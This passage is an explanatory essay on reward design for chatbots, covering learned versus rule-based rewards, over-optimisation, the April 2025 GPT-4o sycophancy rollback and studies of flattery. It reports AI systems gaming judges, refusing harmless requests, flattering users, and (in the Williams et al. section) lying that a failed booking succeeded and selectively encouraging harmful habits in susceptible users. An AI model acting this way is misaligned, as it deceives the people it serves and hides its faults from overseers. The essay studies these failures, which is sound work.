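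The human ratings also had a flaw that shows how a learned reward can go wrong without anyone noticing. They included too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model did not learn that refusing could be a mistake. After the first training run, the dialogue model refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers fixed the data before making the comparison.

### The judge behind the rules

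Only part of such a reward is hand-designed. People at OpenAI wrote the statements, but a trained language model judged whether each was true of a reply, so the results depended heavily on how accurate this grader was. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, graders of four sizes, from smallest to largest, were right 44, 68, 75 and 94 per cent of the time. Chatbots trained with the smaller graders refused more harmless requests, even though the written rules were the same for every grader.

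In other methods, the language model writes the criteria too. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a model write a list of requirements for each instruction. Each requirement should cover one aspect of quality and be easy to verify. The reason is that wrongly passing a bad reply tends to harm training more than wrongly failing a good one, presumably because the policy then produces more of whatever passed. GPT-4o compared the lists and rated the requirements as more precise when the model had seen some candidate replies before writing them than when it had seen only the instruction.

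In the paper's early experiments, a model trained to satisfy checklists sometimes fooled the judge by writing a general overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In the kettle example, that might be "This reply apologises, confirms the refund and explains the next step." A careless judge could mark three checklist items as satisfied, though the reply tells the customer hardly anything. An earlier project, from 2023, had dealt with a similar problem by adding three hand-picked instructions to every evaluation, which amounts to writing more rules when the existing ones fail.

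Judges' errors are especially hard to see when the same judge supplies both the rewards and the test scores, as with MORE and MINT. If the judge overrates a phrase, training will make the phrase more common and the test scores will rise. OpenAI avoided this problem by having people do a blind evaluation.

### Cost, inspection and tacit preferences

Written rules require less human labour than learned reward models. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 replies to tune the grader's instructions, while annotators rated four replies to each of 6,700 prompts, or about 27,000 in all. When the researchers also cut the human data to 518 replies, the resulting model was slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and unnecessary refusals. If the policy changes, a developer can edit a statement and refit the weights, whereas old ratings may need replacing. However, rules require more computation.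 A refusal had 20 features, five of which combined others, so the grader had to answer about 15 questions per reply, while a reward model processes each reply only once.

Rules are also easier to inspect. If the kettle reply scores too low, the developer can see which criterion lowered the score and whether the problem is the wording, the weight or the judge. A learned reward model gives no such breakdown, so developers may discover its biases only after training, as happened with Meta's goodbyes.

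Learned reward models do better with preferences that people have but cannot easily put into words. People can tell a tedious conversation from a lively one, but the hand-designed rewards used in 2016 and 2020 did not capture the difference well. The three reward terms from 2016 did not make single replies clearly better, and the 2020 rewards for sentiment and laughter did not raise users' ratings above the starting point. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this matters even for refusals. When Mu and colleagues removed the reward model's score on safety-related prompts and left only the rules, the chatbot refused harmless requests slightly more often.

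The reverse combination was more useful. Adding the rules to a reward model that human safety ratings had made too cautious reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 per cent. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety data reduced refusals by 10 per cent and improved safety. Mu and colleagues could therefore correct a known fault in a learned reward without collecting new ratings, as long as they could describe the fault in a sentence that the grader interpreted correctly.

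## When a learned reward captures only part of what is wanted

A reward learned from people's reactions can fail even when the training algorithm works perfectly. The reward model may predict the reactions badly, as Meta's did when it gave high scores to misplaced farewells. It may also predict them well, but people may react favourably to something that does them no good. If users like being flattered, for example, a more accurate reward model will still reward flattery.

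### Trading accuracy for warmth

Suppose an assistant has 100 units of effort to spend on each reply. It can use them to check facts, which makes the reply more accurate, or to respond to the user's feelings, which makes it warmer. Each score is the square root of the effort spent on it, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The two qualities matter equally to users in the long run, so the true value of a reply is the average of its two scores. The learned reward comes from immediate reactions, which depend mostly on warmth:

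$$R=0.2\sqrt{a}+0.8\sqrt{w},\qquad a+w=100$$

Here a is the effort spent on accuracy and w is the effort spent on warmth. The policy in the table starts out accurate and rather cold.

| Effort on accuracy | Effort on warmth | Accuracy score | Warmth score | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
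| 6 | 94 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 |

Training helps users at first because the policy was too cold. Once warmth gets more effort than accuracy, further training harms users, but the reward keeps rising. The reward is highest when warmth gets 16 times as much effort as accuracy, which is roughly the last row. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement from 5.4 to 8.2.

One proposed remedy is to constrain accuracy rather than add it to the reward with some weight. The developer requires an accuracy score of at least 7 and maximises the reward within that limit. The policy then puts 49 units into accuracy and 51 into warmth, and the true value is 7.1. Equal weights would give the same result, but only while the scales of the two scores stay the same. If a new reward model doubled all the warmth scores, the policy with equal weights would move to the third row, but the constrained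 policy would not change.

A constraint still requires a separate measure of accuracy and a sensible threshold. A minimum of 4 would give a true value of only 6.6. The closest evidence comes from the GDPO experiments, where rewarding brevity only in correct answers succeeded, but a program could check those answers, which it can't do with advice about a quarrel.

### What happens to omitted attributes

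Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about rewards that leave something out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising indefinitely. A machine maximizes a reward that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others.

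If the process converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is included, so the process would not yet have converged. In the example above, removing accuracy from the reward altogether would move all 100 units to warmth and reduce the true value to 5.0.

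The main theorem is that optimising any such incomplete reward will eventually push the person's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and each adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses as it increases. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

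Accuracy in the example cannot fall below zero, so the damage stops at 5.0, but dangerous medical advice could do much more harm. The theorem also describes optimisation taken to its limit, while developers stop training after a finite number of steps, and it does not establish how soon the harm begins. Good qualities do not always compete, either. In the MINT experiments, scores for progress and emotional quality rose together, presumably because the starting model had room to improve on both.

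Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold constant every attribute the reward omits. A suitable reward on the other attributes will then measure exactly what the person gains, but the machine must protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, again under strong assumptions.

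Revising an assistant's reward regularly would mean collecting new judgements of the current policy's replies and asking what has become worse since the last round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support the idea with proofs but did not test it on a dialogue system.

### How far to optimise

Limiting the amount of optimisation is easier than listing everything that matters. In the table, stopping at the second row would give the best result even with the faulty reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which further optimisation starts to make results worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised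 replies for a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept increasing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

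where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. It did not produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

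The fall comes from errors in the reward model that depend on what the policy does, as with the variance that ELVIS's reward left unexplained. Random errors don't explain it. If the true rewards follow a normal distribution and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward always rises with the measured reward. When the noise and the true rewards have equal variance, the expected true reward rises half as much as the measured reward.

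Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the results also fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, and correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete, and treats it as a systematic consequence of optimising an imperfect measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, saying that true quality can also rise throughout training, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors. A reward model that overrates every reply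 by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks them correctly.

How much optimisation is safe should depend on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true reward across replies, and p the fraction of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 500, the logarithm is 6.9, and the gain cannot exceed 3.7 standard deviations however far the policy moves. Raising this limit to 4 would take about three times as many comparisons. The formula suggests letting K grow with the logarithm of M, so doubling M would justify raising K by only 0.7.

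Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, even with noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, growth with log M itself fitted about equally well. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled replies, leaving tests with human judgements and actual policy training to future work. A developer also cannot observe p directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining why data helps slowly than for deciding when to stop.

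Another common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust replies that they score differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to include uncertainty. They can catch errors that differ between the models, but if all the models learned from raters who preferred flattery, their scores will agree and the error will go unnoticed. Su and colleagues' success model similarly missed failures with high confidence.

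Over-optimisation curves have a similar limitation. They compare a proxy with a gold model, which in Gao and colleagues' experiment was trained on human preferences. If the people who gave those preferences liked flattery, the gold score could rise as replies became more flattering, and the curve would show no problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

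OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Automatic evaluations before release were also favourable, and the small number of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to follow the users' reactions over the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

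OpenAI could observe these facts directly, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. It says it believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Adding a reward can weaken the primary one even if nobody lowers the other weights. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and a new one gets 0.25, the primary reward's share of the total falls to 80 per cent. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

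The live tests were poorly suited to finding the fault because they partly repeated the training reward. OpenAI says they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. In the example with accuracy and warmth, a live test that reproduced the learned reward would score the last row above the second, 8.2 to 7.1.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider blocking releases over problems with personality or honesty, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for users to give direct feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it gave no results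 for the new approach.

### Whether people rate flattery higher

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people and how they judge it. Eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

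| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People nevertheless preferred the replies that had this effect. In a preprint covering the first experiment and the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A reward fitted to any of these ratings would favour the sycophantic replies.

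The size of the preference is harder to interpret. In the live chat, the researchers told the other version to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the ratings compare flattery with condemnation. A balanced adviser might have been rated higher. The study also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts from participants' own lives, so some people may have been right to feel more justified. It measured intentions after one conversation, so it is unknown how many participants would have apologised.

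In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training on people's judgements of usefulness might therefore produce a less flattering assistant than training on their choices of which system to talk to.

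*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective persona with an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones. Participants rated the objective persona lowest for respect, averaging 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic. It made people less confident of their opinions in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary assistant. The number of exchanges hardly differed between the personas, so a reward based on conversation length would have scored them about equally.

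Many people dislike obvious flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found many complaints in users' discussions that opening compliments get in the way. Some users described becoming dependent on ChatGPT's approval. But people who discuss flattery online have already noticed it, so their views may differ from those of people who give a thumbs-up and move on.

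A separate test for flattery seems feasible if researchers ask about it directly. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the average sycophancy ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of a high-sycophancy bot would exceed one of a low-sycophancy bot about 95 per cent of the time. Average excitement ratings differed by only 0.46 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 63 per cent, so a detector that looked for enthusiastic language would miss much of the flattery.

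Real flattery may be subtler than flattery from a bot built to flatter. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical model. People may recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire but miss it when the subject is their own quarrel. Raters with no stake in the answer could help, though they know less about what the user needed.

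### Manipulating the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training on approval continues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, and other language models rated the conversations. The researchers then used KTO to make the approved replies more likely, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

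In one setting, a booking tool failed, but users saw only what the assistant wrote. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

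The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others proper advice. It learned this because treating the two groups differently earns the most approval. Suppose ordinary users approve only of honest advice and susceptible users approve only of encouragement. Honest advice for everyone then earns 98 per cent approval, encouragement for everyone earns 2 per cent, and giving each group what it approves of earns 100 per cent. A developer would see approval rise by two points and, in a random sample of 100 conversations, would find about two bad ones.

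The usual safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the setting involving harmful habits. When GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because they contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

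No real users took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated ones to approve of harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues found that training on annotators' feedback can lead a model to mislead the annotators about factual and programming questions.

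### Ratings after the outcome is known

A user may approve of an assistant's false claim to have booked a plane ticket, but will no longer approve after learning at the airport that it doesn't exist. Asking for ratings after the outcome is known should therefore discourage lies that users eventually discover. A developer can wait for the outcome, or simulate it and show the simulation to the rater. Simulation avoids the delay, but it has to predict the consequences correctly.

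Delayed ratings bring back the problem of late rewards. Fewer people answer a question a week later, and by then many other events have influenced the result. Delayed ratings may also do little to reduce flattery. If an assistant convinces a user that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, the user may still be grateful a month later, without knowing that an apology would have saved the friendship.

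Rewarding long-term outcomes can also give the policy an incentive to influence how users will feel later. Williams and colleagues note that some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when systems are trained to maximise reward over many steps. Their trials with up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour than those with one or two, but the training was too unstable to settle the question. The choice of outcome also matters, because rewarding continued use of the assistant rewards making users dependent on it.

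### Failures that hand-designed rewards share

The theorem about omitted attributes also applies to hand-designed rewards, because it does not depend on how the attributes were chosen. For example, the standard reward for telephone systems has no term for courtesy, and collecting more ratings cannot correct this because the formula doesn't use ratings. A policy can also exploit approval when the reward is written by hand. A rule that gives points when users say "thanks" or laugh will reward flattery whenever it produces those responses.

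Both kinds of reward can also lead a policy to pursue a step towards the goal instead of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate state makes the best policy stay there. The final goal carries a much larger reward, but reaching it commits the policy to a long period without reward. A designer can cause this problem by adding a bonus for progress, as with the restaurant guide that keeps asking for the kind of food. Raters can cause it by giving high marks to replies that seem about to solve the problem.

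A hand-designed reward has an advantage where a program can check the result. If the booking assistant's reward had depended on a ticket appearing in the airline's database, neither lying about a failed booking nor talking the user out of the trip would have earned any reward. But the same check would have given full reward for a ticket the user did not want, much as the appointment system overrated unwanted appointments.
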